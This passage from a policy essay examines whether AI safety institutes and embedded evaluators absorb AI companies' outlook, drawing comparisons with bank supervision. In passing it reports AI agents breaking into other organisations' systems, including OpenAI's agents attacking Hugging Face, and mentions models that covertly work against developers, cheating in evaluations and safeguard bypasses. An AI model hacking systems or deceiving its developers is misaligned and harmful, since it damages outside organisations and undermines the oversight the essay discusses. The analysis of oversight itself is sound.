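| Chris Fall | US director, April to July 2026 | Energy Department, MITRE |

Four of the six had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That share is high, but the six are prominent people, not a random sample. A proper count would also track junior staff, as Lucca and colleagues tracked bank regulators using online CVs. The two who had led the US centre came from government and, in Fall's case, from a research non-profit, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reported.

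People also move from the institutes to AI companies. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the US institute. Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, but she remains AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two departures are too few to show where departing staff usually go.

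The institutes and the companies also do research together. In 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study of how a small number of planted documents can corrupt a language model. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that AISI launched in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control. Academics who apply to the fund are therefore seeking grants from a programme that AISI runs and that a company it tests helps to pay for.

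None of this is improper. Researchers need access to models to study how they fail, and AISI could hardly have built a technical team in 2023 without hiring from the companies. But a tester who has co-written a paper with a developer's staff knows them as colleagues and will probably see them at the next conference.

### How well Kwak's conditions fit

Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most under five conditions. The easiest one to document at AISI is similarity between regulators and people in industry, at least for the institute's technical leaders. In 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit from the Bay Area and to be near Anthropic and OpenAI. But AISI pays less than the private sector, and people who accept a pay cut to test models for a government may differ from the colleagues they leave behind, just as bankers who become supervisors may differ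 from other bankers.

AI companies also have a social purpose that officials can identify with. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want powerful AI to benefit humanity, and safety researchers in government presumably want that too. The US centre's official goals are even closer to the companies' commercial goals. A NIST presentation (2026) listed among them supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping the international environment in favour of American AI. But testers also aim to find dangers before anyone gets hurt, and those who take professional pride in breaking a model's safeguards have a good reason to embarrass its developer.

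AI companies have very high status. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the days before his warning to parliament, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But an AISI researcher in late 2026 has less reason to be in awe of AI companies than a bank supervisor had to be in awe of banks in 2005. AISI has some status of its own. *Science* has published its work on persuasion, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. The 2026 incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems also can't have added much to the companies' prestige.

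De Zoete wrote to the chairman of a House of Commons committee that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic". Testing a model before release requires frequent conversation, so daily contact is weak evidence that the people involved are friends. Nearly all of the contact is with companies, since members of the public who might be harmed by a model have no reason to talk to its testers every day.

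The last condition is that issues are complex and it is unclear who would benefit from each policy. AI testing is certainly complex. The US centre's research blog at NIST features work on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which can make a score misleading. A tester may rely on the developer, who knows the model best, to interpret a strange result. Still, a success rate on a fixed set of tasks leaves less room for deference than a bank's own risk model did, because another team with access can run the same tasks. Trust matters more when somebody has to decide whether a 10 percent success rate is alarming.

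### Have companies shaped the institutes' outlook?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, was an early attempt to study capture in AI policy. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues get attention, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. Cultural capture through status and capture of the media each came up in 7.

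Seven out of 17 is enough to take the idea seriously, but the interviews record what experts believed about influence. When officials agree with companies, experts have as much trouble as anyone else telling whether the officials admire the companies or were persuaded by them. The interviews also covered American AI policy in general and took place before most of the events that would test the institutes' independence. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues on more theoretical grounds that AI safety rules are vulnerable to capture by companies with a financial stake in them.

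Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked at what people said in public. She analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and grouped passages by theme. Three assumptions kept recurring among industry witnesses and senators:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies' success at it serves American values.

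She argues that industry used these assumptions to make strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic.

Her best evidence is that senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that current systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". We would expect this if senators were picking up the industry's outlook without examining it closely.

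It is harder to tell who influenced whom. One of Leach's examples of a shared assumption is the image of a genie that can't be put back in the bottle. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used it at the third hearing, but Senator Cory Booker had already used it at the first. Booker may have picked up the cliché from someone else in the industry or from the wider culture. Leach also counts 21 witnesses in one place and elsewhere says that industry made up ten of sixteen participants. The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who have criticised AI companies but whom she classes partly as industry.

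The hearings concern legislators, most of whom never worked in AI. If senators absorbed the industry's assumptions without sharing its training, AISI's researchers might also hold them for reasons other than shared careers. One of these assumptions is now close to official policy. NIST's website gives the US centre the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so helping American companies abroad is part of an employee's job there, regardless of what she thinks of the people who run them.

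### The charge of capture by the safety movement

Other critics think the institutes have absorbed the outlook of an AI safety movement that many companies resist. The movement, which is older than most of the leading companies, grew up among researchers and philanthropists who worried that advanced AI could escape human control. Irving, Christiano and Leung, all listed in the table above, came from the parts of the industry where people worry most about its products. Irving and Christiano had led research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and Leung had worked on governance.

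Critics of the movement make a similar complaint about funding. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. It also supported fellowships that placed technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics think such programmes let one group's fears pass for neutral expertise.

AISI's letter to the prime minister fits this account because it raises doubts about safety that a company trying to sell much more capable AI systems would not choose to raise with a prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for such systems, as quoted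 in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

However, some company leaders have warned of the same danger, and the movement and the companies are hard to separate. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, and Moskovitz was an early investor. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture regulation. On his view, a safety institute that took Anthropic's warnings seriously would be serving one company against its rivals.

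The word "capture" usually fits this charge badly. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires the regulated industry to turn policy towards its own interest, and a movement with no product to sell is not a regulated industry. Strict rules could qualify if a safety-minded company wanted them because they would hurt its competitors. But the psychological process would be the same whether or not the word applies. An official could give someone's argument too much credit because they trained together, whether that person is a safety researcher or a banker.

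The two accounts lead to different predictions. Testers who identify with AI companies in general should be more lenient than outsiders towards all of them, while testers who identify with the safety movement should be more lenient towards companies the movement trusts than towards those it thinks reckless. Researchers could look for these patterns by hiding the developer's name from people who interpret test results, though at present they would have few results to use.

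### Is there anyone else to ask?

The most charitable explanation for the overlap is that nobody outside the industry knows enough. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites the view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies, and so have to turn to the industry's experts. He takes this as a reason to avoid special laws for AI and leave disputes to general legal principles. But courts would depend on the industry too, because a judge in a negligence case about an AI model would need expert witnesses, many of them from the same companies.

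Some evidence suggests that officials have sources of knowledge besides AI companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments that organisations and individuals sent to American agencies on 40 AI policy questions. Allowing for length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm officials with technical material.

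But a citation count doesn't measure how useful the evidence was, and AISI gets little of its information from public comments. It needs to know what an unreleased model can do, and no university can tell it that without the developer's cooperation. So the case for hiring from companies is strongest for people who know how to test such models. It is weaker for people who decide which harms matter, because a sociologist, a nurse or a police officer may know more about that.

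The shortage may also ease with time. AI safety non-profits around the world use AISI's testing tools, so people can increasingly learn to test models without working for a developer first. If many people learned this way and AISI still recruited mainly from two or three companies, it would be harder to argue that it had to.

### Unfavourable findings and withheld models

AISI published findings unfavourable to Anthropic and OpenAI models in August and September 2026. These findings are evidence that AISI does not simply defer to the companies, because it relies on both for access to their models and neither is likely to have welcomed the publicity. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking would be weaker evidence, because it can also advertise the model's abilities.

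AISI has also become more open since 2024. That year, it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass their safeguards, but it refused to name the models or their makers.

Published findings are only part of the record, however. deHaan and colleagues could not see investigations that the SEC had quietly dropped, and outsiders can't see AISI results that never became a report or warnings that the institute softened before publication. A more revealing study, like the one of SEC reviewers and their old audit firms, would check whether testers who once worked at OpenAI find fewer faults in OpenAI's models than their colleagues do. It would take years to produce a reliable answer because there are so few testers and models.

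Dependence on access could also make AISI cautious, even if its staff felt no loyalty to the companies. Suppose a tester values one candid report as highly as one future test, and she expects to test 12 more of a company's models. If candour raises the chance of losing access to all 12 by 10 percentage points, she would lose 1.2 tests on average, so she would tone the report down even if her only aim were to protect the public. She should be candid only if the added risk is below one in 12, or about 8 percent. A legal right to test models would remove this reason for caution, but it wouldn't change the mind of a tester who shared the company's outlook.

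AISI's access to models has been unreliable from the beginning. By May 2024, three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give it the early access they had agreed to. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, something the company had not done before. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company replied to ITPro's request for confirmation.

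The known facts don't support reading this as punishment for the August findings. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. A senior American official said the later request had been policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI, meanwhile, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

AISI published its findings in September, the same month as these setbacks, when its access must have looked especially fragile. That suggests the institute was not easily frightened, although it may have published before the White House made its request. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him acknowledging that a country that relies on somebody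 else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If permission now depends on Washington as well as on the companies, AISI has reason to avoid upsetting both. IMF economists who felt uncomfortable contradicting American officials before 2008 were in a similar position.

The US centre's conduct looks worse and is also harder to interpret. It stopped publishing its safety research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Some critics fear the centre will tone down its findings in deference to the industry. Others think being closer to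 the president could bring it more influence and money.

The centre's staff need not sympathise with AI companies for this kind of silence to occur. A centre with a tiny budget, frequent departures and three directors in a year might publish little anyway, and the White House can tell it to keep quiet. When the government reorganised the centre in 2025, NIST (2025) described it as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. Pressure from politicians is a sufficient explanation, as it was for the Financial Services Authority before 2008. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that not every company wants it weak. OpenAI may also expect a federal tester to be easier to deal with than the alternatives.

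### Which risks the institutes choose to test

Shared assumptions may affect which tests researchers choose more than how they report the results. A researcher can report every hacking test honestly and still never ask whether a model treats welfare claimants unfairly. This can happen without pressure from any company, because she and her colleagues don't think of that question as part of their job. In interviews with Wei and his co-authors, experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence.

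In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that many evaluators had told it existing methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies had commercial reasons to concentrate on performance and on safety failures that might hurt their reputation, and paid less attention to wider harm to society. A government safety institute that hires the people who developed those methods will probably start with the same tests. Leach also complains that talk of AI's future draws attention away from present harms, such as automated scams against older Americans and environmental damage that falls disproportionately on Black communities.

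But ministers also shaped the institute's agenda. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it openly announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An emphasis on weapons, hacking and loss of control fits the outlook of the safety movement, which cares most about catastrophes, as well as that of the companies. The emphasis may also be right, since a tester with limited time could reasonably start with whatever might kill the most people.

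Practical limits also affect what AISI tests. Its researchers can test a model's hacking skills on their own computers, but they would need a benefits office's records to find out how the same model treats claimants. To find out whether it leaves out harms from habit or necessity, AISI could ask people with no background in AI research to rank the harms they would want tested, and publish its reasons for leaving out any they ranked highly. If the reason was usually a lack of data, the institute would need wider powers to collect it. Shared background would be a much more likely explanation if its researchers had never considered the harm.

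## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

AISI's testers are civil servants who deal with AI companies from outside. Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to its staff and systems, so they have more opportunity to learn what goes on there and to absorb the company's outlook. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let in embedded evaluators, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer.

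Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its public release, but some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is still training the model or using it internally. The danger may also depend on whether the company's monitoring works and how its staff respond to warning signs, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't check either.

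### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, including direct conversations with staff, but said many details were still being worked out. Accenture said the team would work alongside Anthropic's internal teams.

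On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter writer thezvi covered the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
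| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four appeared to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

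Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's evaluators may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

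### How the terms could affect loyalty

Kwak's theory implies that a list of approved contacts should weaken cultural capture, because an evaluator who can talk to few people will make few friends. But she will see those few repeatedly, and OpenAI has chosen them. The terms allow OpenAI to pick people who are good at explaining its decisions, in which case she may leave with a higher opinion of the company than if she had talked to employees at random. They also allow it to pick whoever knows most about the models, which would be harmless.

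Time on site also matters, since the Swiss officers favoured their own platoon after three weeks of training together. OpenAI's earlier trial of embedded evaluation, from 21 July to 11 August, also lasted three weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave the researchers devices that never left the building and had someone accompany them on site. They still found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, so three weeks among OpenAI's staff evidently didn't make them reluctant to look for faults.

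Apollo's evaluators will stay more than five times as long, but there will be six of them. Mas and Moretti found that supermarket cashiers responded to the colleagues who could see them. An evaluator who works beside five sceptical teammates has somebody to impress other than her hosts, whereas a lone researcher with an escort may not. The six could also come to share their hosts' views together, especially if they already like the people they are assessing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three earlier pieces of joint work with OpenAI, so some of the people involved will already know each other.

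Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing two further conditions. Company employees would observe embedded teams as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Both conditions are meant to protect trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern when the same person could otherwise work at OpenAI one day and Anthropic the next. But observation would put evaluators in daily contact with a company employee. An evaluator confined to one company could also become attached only to that company, and would lose the chance to notice when a rival handles the same problem better.

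How much cultural capture matters depends on what the evaluator has to judge. The OpenAI projects mostly concern models and tests. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says it wants its evaluators to check this. An evaluator who reports that a team skipped a safety check will probably embarrass people she socializes with, whereas reporting that a model misbehaved need not. If Anthropic's evaluators get the access and task the company has described, their work will be more useful than a narrow technical assessment but also more exposed to cultural capture.

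### Bank examiners with desks inside the bank

The closest precedent is the resident bank examiner, who works in the bank's offices all year. In 2012 roughly a hundred examiners from the OCC and the New York Fed worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but neither agency had stationed anyone in the unit whose London traders lost more than $6 billion that year. An evaluator whose contract covers one training run could likewise miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

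In 2013 the OCC invited a team of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review how it oversaw large and midsize banks. The team questioned basing examiners permanently at banks, partly because the examiners might lose their objectivity. The OCC kept its resident teams, but in 2014 it formalized the rotation of examiners and gave a bigger role to specialists who compare risks across banks. The review shows what experienced supervisors feared, but they had not measured whether resident examiners were more lenient.

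Some evidence suggests that having supervisors nearby makes banks more prudent. The economists Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after the OCC closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks. If nearby supervisors had mainly been doing the banks favours, losing them should not have made the banks less prudent. But these supervisors were based in field offices, not inside the banks, and the study doesn't show whether supervisors based inside a bank would have been more effective or more lenient.

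Bank examiners have powers that Apollo's evaluators lack. An OCC examiner may by law look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. She works for the public, and the bank can't choose her, restrict her to approved staff or decline to have her back. Apollo's evaluators have only the powers their agreement with OpenAI gives them. OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

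Cultural capture is harder to detect in an evaluator who can't compel a company to provide records. If an examiner with full legal powers fails to pursue a problem, one can ask why she didn't use them. An evaluator who does the same may have grown fond of her hosts, or she may have asked for the records and been refused. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how such limits affected its work, which should help readers tell the difference.

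Embedded evaluations are also smaller in scale than bank supervision. Six people working for four months put in 24 person-months, which a hundred examiners would match in about a week. Evaluators have much less time to form attachments than examiners, who could spend years at one bank. But examiners usually arrived as bank supervisors among traders and salespeople, whereas embedded evaluators join people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences as they do. Evaluators therefore start with much of the familiarity that an examiner might acquire on the job.

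### A small field

METR shows how close these ties can be. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. In one evaluation report, METR disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR added in the report that some people directly involved in the project had "close personal relationships" with company staff.

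METR deserves credit for publishing this, since readers could not have learnt it from the test results. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. This is sensible, but METR must still judge how much bias to accept for a scarce skill, and people are not very good at making that judgment when their friends are involved. NPR quotes Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed the safety of nuclear systems and worked on AI evaluations for the British government. He thinks people with the necessary expertise will probably have met some of the companies' staff at some point in their careers. He is probably right, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

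David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That addresses material capture, but the critics' complaint is at least partly about friendship. The critics haven't shown that these friendships changed a finding. If the friendships did affect METR's findings, we would expect it to be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, so its work with Anthropic deserves the closest attention. METR is in talks with Anthropic about taking part in embedded evaluation there at its own expense.

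Accenture has nearly the opposite problem. Its evaluators come from a consultancy, so they are likely to have fewer old friends in Anthropic's research teams. But Anthropic pays for their work, and the two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained to use its model Claude and that Accenture would have a practice dedicated to it. A Faculty evaluator might therefore see Anthropic as a partner whose success is good for her own firm, and this material interest could lead her to identify with Anthropic as well.

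On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, their minimum conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or reward it based on its findings. METR would apparently meet these conditions, while Accenture would have trouble with the one on other business. All three conditions concern material ties, so neither organization would have to disclose its staff's friendships.

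Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. According to thezvi, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which suggests it isn't simply trying to join OpenAI. But its work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so in practice its staff may become close to colleagues of those researchers, and "evaluator" may be the wrong word for them.

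The first major investigation by outsiders inside OpenAI shows how hard it is to trace such influence. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood examined the company's records. They expected two days on site but got six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. But they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been left out.

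An evaluator's sympathy for people at a company would probably show in tone and emphasis, because she can soften an adjective without thinking she has hidden anything. But the researchers gave a strategic reason for at least some of their choices, and it would apply even to an evaluator who disliked OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's comments may also have been right. Comparing the drafts would show what changed, but to tell whether friendship influenced the changes, one would also need to know how the researchers treat companies where they have no friends.

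### The dismissals at OpenAI

These networks could spread a company's outlook to the evaluators, but they can also carry information and criticism the other way. A dispute at OpenAI suggests how much that may depend on the same personal ties.

News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

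Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had tried to get it removed. All three researchers thought the reasons were pretexts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning about the company's declining ability to monitor what its agents think.

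OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and it told *Fortune* of a pattern of misconduct that it did not link to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. The company has not said publicly what any of them did, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished candour or a real breach of confidence.

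According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak and Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning. When it came out, Korbak, previously at Anthropic, worked at AISI, and Balesni worked at Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. Their co-authors included Barnes of METR, Apollo's head Marius Hobbhahn, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who later investigated the Hugging Face attack.

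To deal with METR, OpenAI chose Korbak, who had already written a paper with METR's founder. A critic of shared networks would call this a conflict of interest, with some justification. But the investigation he helped with revealed the scale of an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which would be surprising if these friendships mainly served to protect the company. Shared training may have helped Korbak explain the records and helped the investigators ask for the right ones. However, METR might have got as much from a contact it had never met, since OpenAI had agreed to the investigation.

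The case also suggests that an evaluator who identifies with a company's staff may not favour the company, because AI companies' employees don't all share their management's views. Well over a thousand of them had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading companies. An evaluator who befriends some of the signatories may leave more critical of OpenAI than when she arrived. She might still trust her friends too much and give too little credit to an executive who disagrees with them.

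It therefore matters which employees evaluators get to know. Balesni later said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access that sounded far short of what Altman had promised. The three have since argued that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They are hardly neutral about OpenAI, but they know better than most people how an evaluator learns things there.

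They also said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If they are right, employees who want to criticise the company's decisions to an evaluator now have a reason to keep quiet that those who want to defend them don't. An employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can still approach its evaluators, but she will know that they have to tell OpenAI before she can say much.

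## Which safeguards address shared identity

An evaluator who refuses every payment from OpenAI can still give too much weight to what her friends there tell her. She could obey every gift ban and limit on outside business, and truthfully report nothing on her disclosure forms.

Keeping evaluators and companies apart would address friendship more directly, but Kwak thinks that removing the human element from regulation is not feasible and probably not desirable. Separation would do particular harm in AI. A bank regulator that refuses to hire from JPMorgan can recruit from thousands of other banks, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An institute that refused to hire from any of them would exclude most of the people who have ever trained such a model. Most of the proposed safeguards therefore accept some closeness and try to limit its effect on judgement.

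### Cooling-off periods

The term covers two kinds of rule. An exit rule restricts what officials may do after they leave, such as working for a firm they supervised or lobbying their old agency. An arrival rule stops officials hired from the industry from working on matters that involve their former employers. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari 2012) surveys proposals of both kinds.

Exit rules act mainly on career incentives, although Kwak hopes they would also weaken identification with the industry. The effect may be small, since economists estimated that a two-year ban would reduce SEC lawyers' leniency by only 0.5 percent. Friendships can also survive a change of employer. At a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Senator Sherrod Brown cited news that a New York Fed examiner had moved to Goldman Sachs and then received confidential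 information from an old colleague. Brown thought this was almost certainly illegal, so the two had apparently ignored an existing rule.

Arrival rules address relationships and loyalty to a particular firm. The best evidence for them is that SEC reviewers who came from an audit firm missed more errors in accounts their former firm had audited. Keeping them off those accounts for their first few years would have avoided much of the problem, and the SEC would have lost little expertise because they could have reviewed other companies.

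Veltrop and de Haan argue that cooling-off periods would do little, because the supervisors in their survey did not stop identifying with finance after they left it. This is a fair objection to a rule that relies on loyalty fading within a year or two. But a cooling-off period on arrival also separates a recruit from her former colleagues, which helps even if her loyalty never fades. The survey provides little evidence about cooling-off periods on exit, because it had no question about which jobs supervisors hoped to get next.

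An AI safety institute with enough staff could use an arrival rule, under which someone who had just left OpenAI would start by testing Google's models. A long exit ban would be riskier, because the UK institute already pays less than the companies and a researcher kept out of industry for two years would return to a field that had changed a great deal.

### Rotation

Rotation moves supervisors between firms before they grow too attached to the people at any one of them, so it mostly limits personal relationships. An examiner who moves from Goldman Sachs to Citigroup loses daily contact with Goldman's staff, but she still works among bankers and may identify with them as much as before.

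In mid-2011, the New York Fed abruptly rotated its examiners at JPMorgan Chase, replacing almost all of the roughly 40 to add expertise and prevent "cozy ties" with executives, according to a *New York Times* report reposted on dagblog. According to Treasury & Risk's *Fed Oversight of JPMorgan Marred by Changing of Guard* (2012), the new examiners lacked a deep understanding of the bank just as its investment office was taking the risks that led to the huge London trading loss. However, the officials who blamed the turnover spoke anonymously and had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, and the old team might have missed the trades too.

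The New York Fed plausibly lost knowledge of the bank when it moved its examiners, and much of that loss came from moving all 40 at once. If it had staggered the moves over five years, eight examiners would have changed each year and the other 32 could have taught the new ones about the bank.

Veltrop and de Haan say their data don't support rotation either, because supervisors' identification with finance did not depend on how long they had worked at the agency. But the survey measured time at the agency, while rotation limits time with one bank, and a supervisor with ten years' service may have changed banks three times.

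Respondents also answered the survey only once, so it could not show whether any of them changed. Suppose a supervisor's identification with finance falls by 0.1 points a year. Supervisors who joined ten years ago, when finance had more prestige, started at 4.2 and are now at 3.2. If this year's recruits start at 3.2, a survey taken today would show no difference between the groups, even though everyone in the older group had changed. The same problem could hide a rise. The survey is therefore weak evidence against rotation.

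Veltrop and de Haan also cite the economist Ernesto Dal Bó for the view that term limits can make supervisors more lenient, because people who must soon leave worry about their reputation with future employers. That is a good argument against short contracts but not against rotation, since examiners who rotate keep their jobs.

AI institutes that test several companies' models could rotate staff between companies and lose only a modest amount of knowledge about each company's systems. Embedded evaluators would be harder to rotate, because the companies have discussed barring anyone who works inside one company from working at another.

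### What the New York Fed changed

Rotation was only one part of the New York Fed's response to David Beim's 2009 report. Beim had found deference, a timid hierarchy, and gatekeepers who used their authority to protect the banks, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report as saying that examiners based at banks often believed "a non-confrontational style" would help them do their work.

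William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told the Senate in 2014 that he had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. Willingness to speak up now counted in examiners' annual reviews, and teams had to spend more time at headquarters. Supervisors more often compared several banks at once. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve made the most important decisions, and only three of its 16 members were from New York.

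These changes mostly affect examiners' relationships. An examiner who spends half the week among other examiners has more reason to care what they think of her, and a committee member in Washington doesn't have to face the bank's staff the next morning. The large-bank teams spent about 55 percent of their hours on site in 2014, down from about 90 percent over the previous decade.

It is much less clear that examiners became tougher. Dudley cited as evidence of success that the largest banks had more than doubled their core capital since 2009, but new capital rules and stress tests could have achieved that even if examiners were as deferential as ever. Senators pointed to recordings that Carmen Segarra made after the 2011 reorganisation. The recordings prompted an internal investigation, after which the Federal Reserve announced further changes to supervision, according to American Banker's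 *Fed Announces Supervision Changes Following Internal Probe*. The Board in Washington also took control of large-bank supervision away from New York, and Good Authority, a political science site, presumed that the Board was worried about capture. Nobody seems to have measured examiners' deference before and after these changes.

In 2017 Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer who was temporarily running the OCC, paused the agency's plan to move its own examiners out of banks, partly because New York offices are expensive. He told Bloomberg News he didn't accept that working on site leads to capture. The New York Fed still describes continuous supervision by dedicated teams, so its reforms reduced daily contact with banks without ending it.

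### A stronger profession and a wider mix of people

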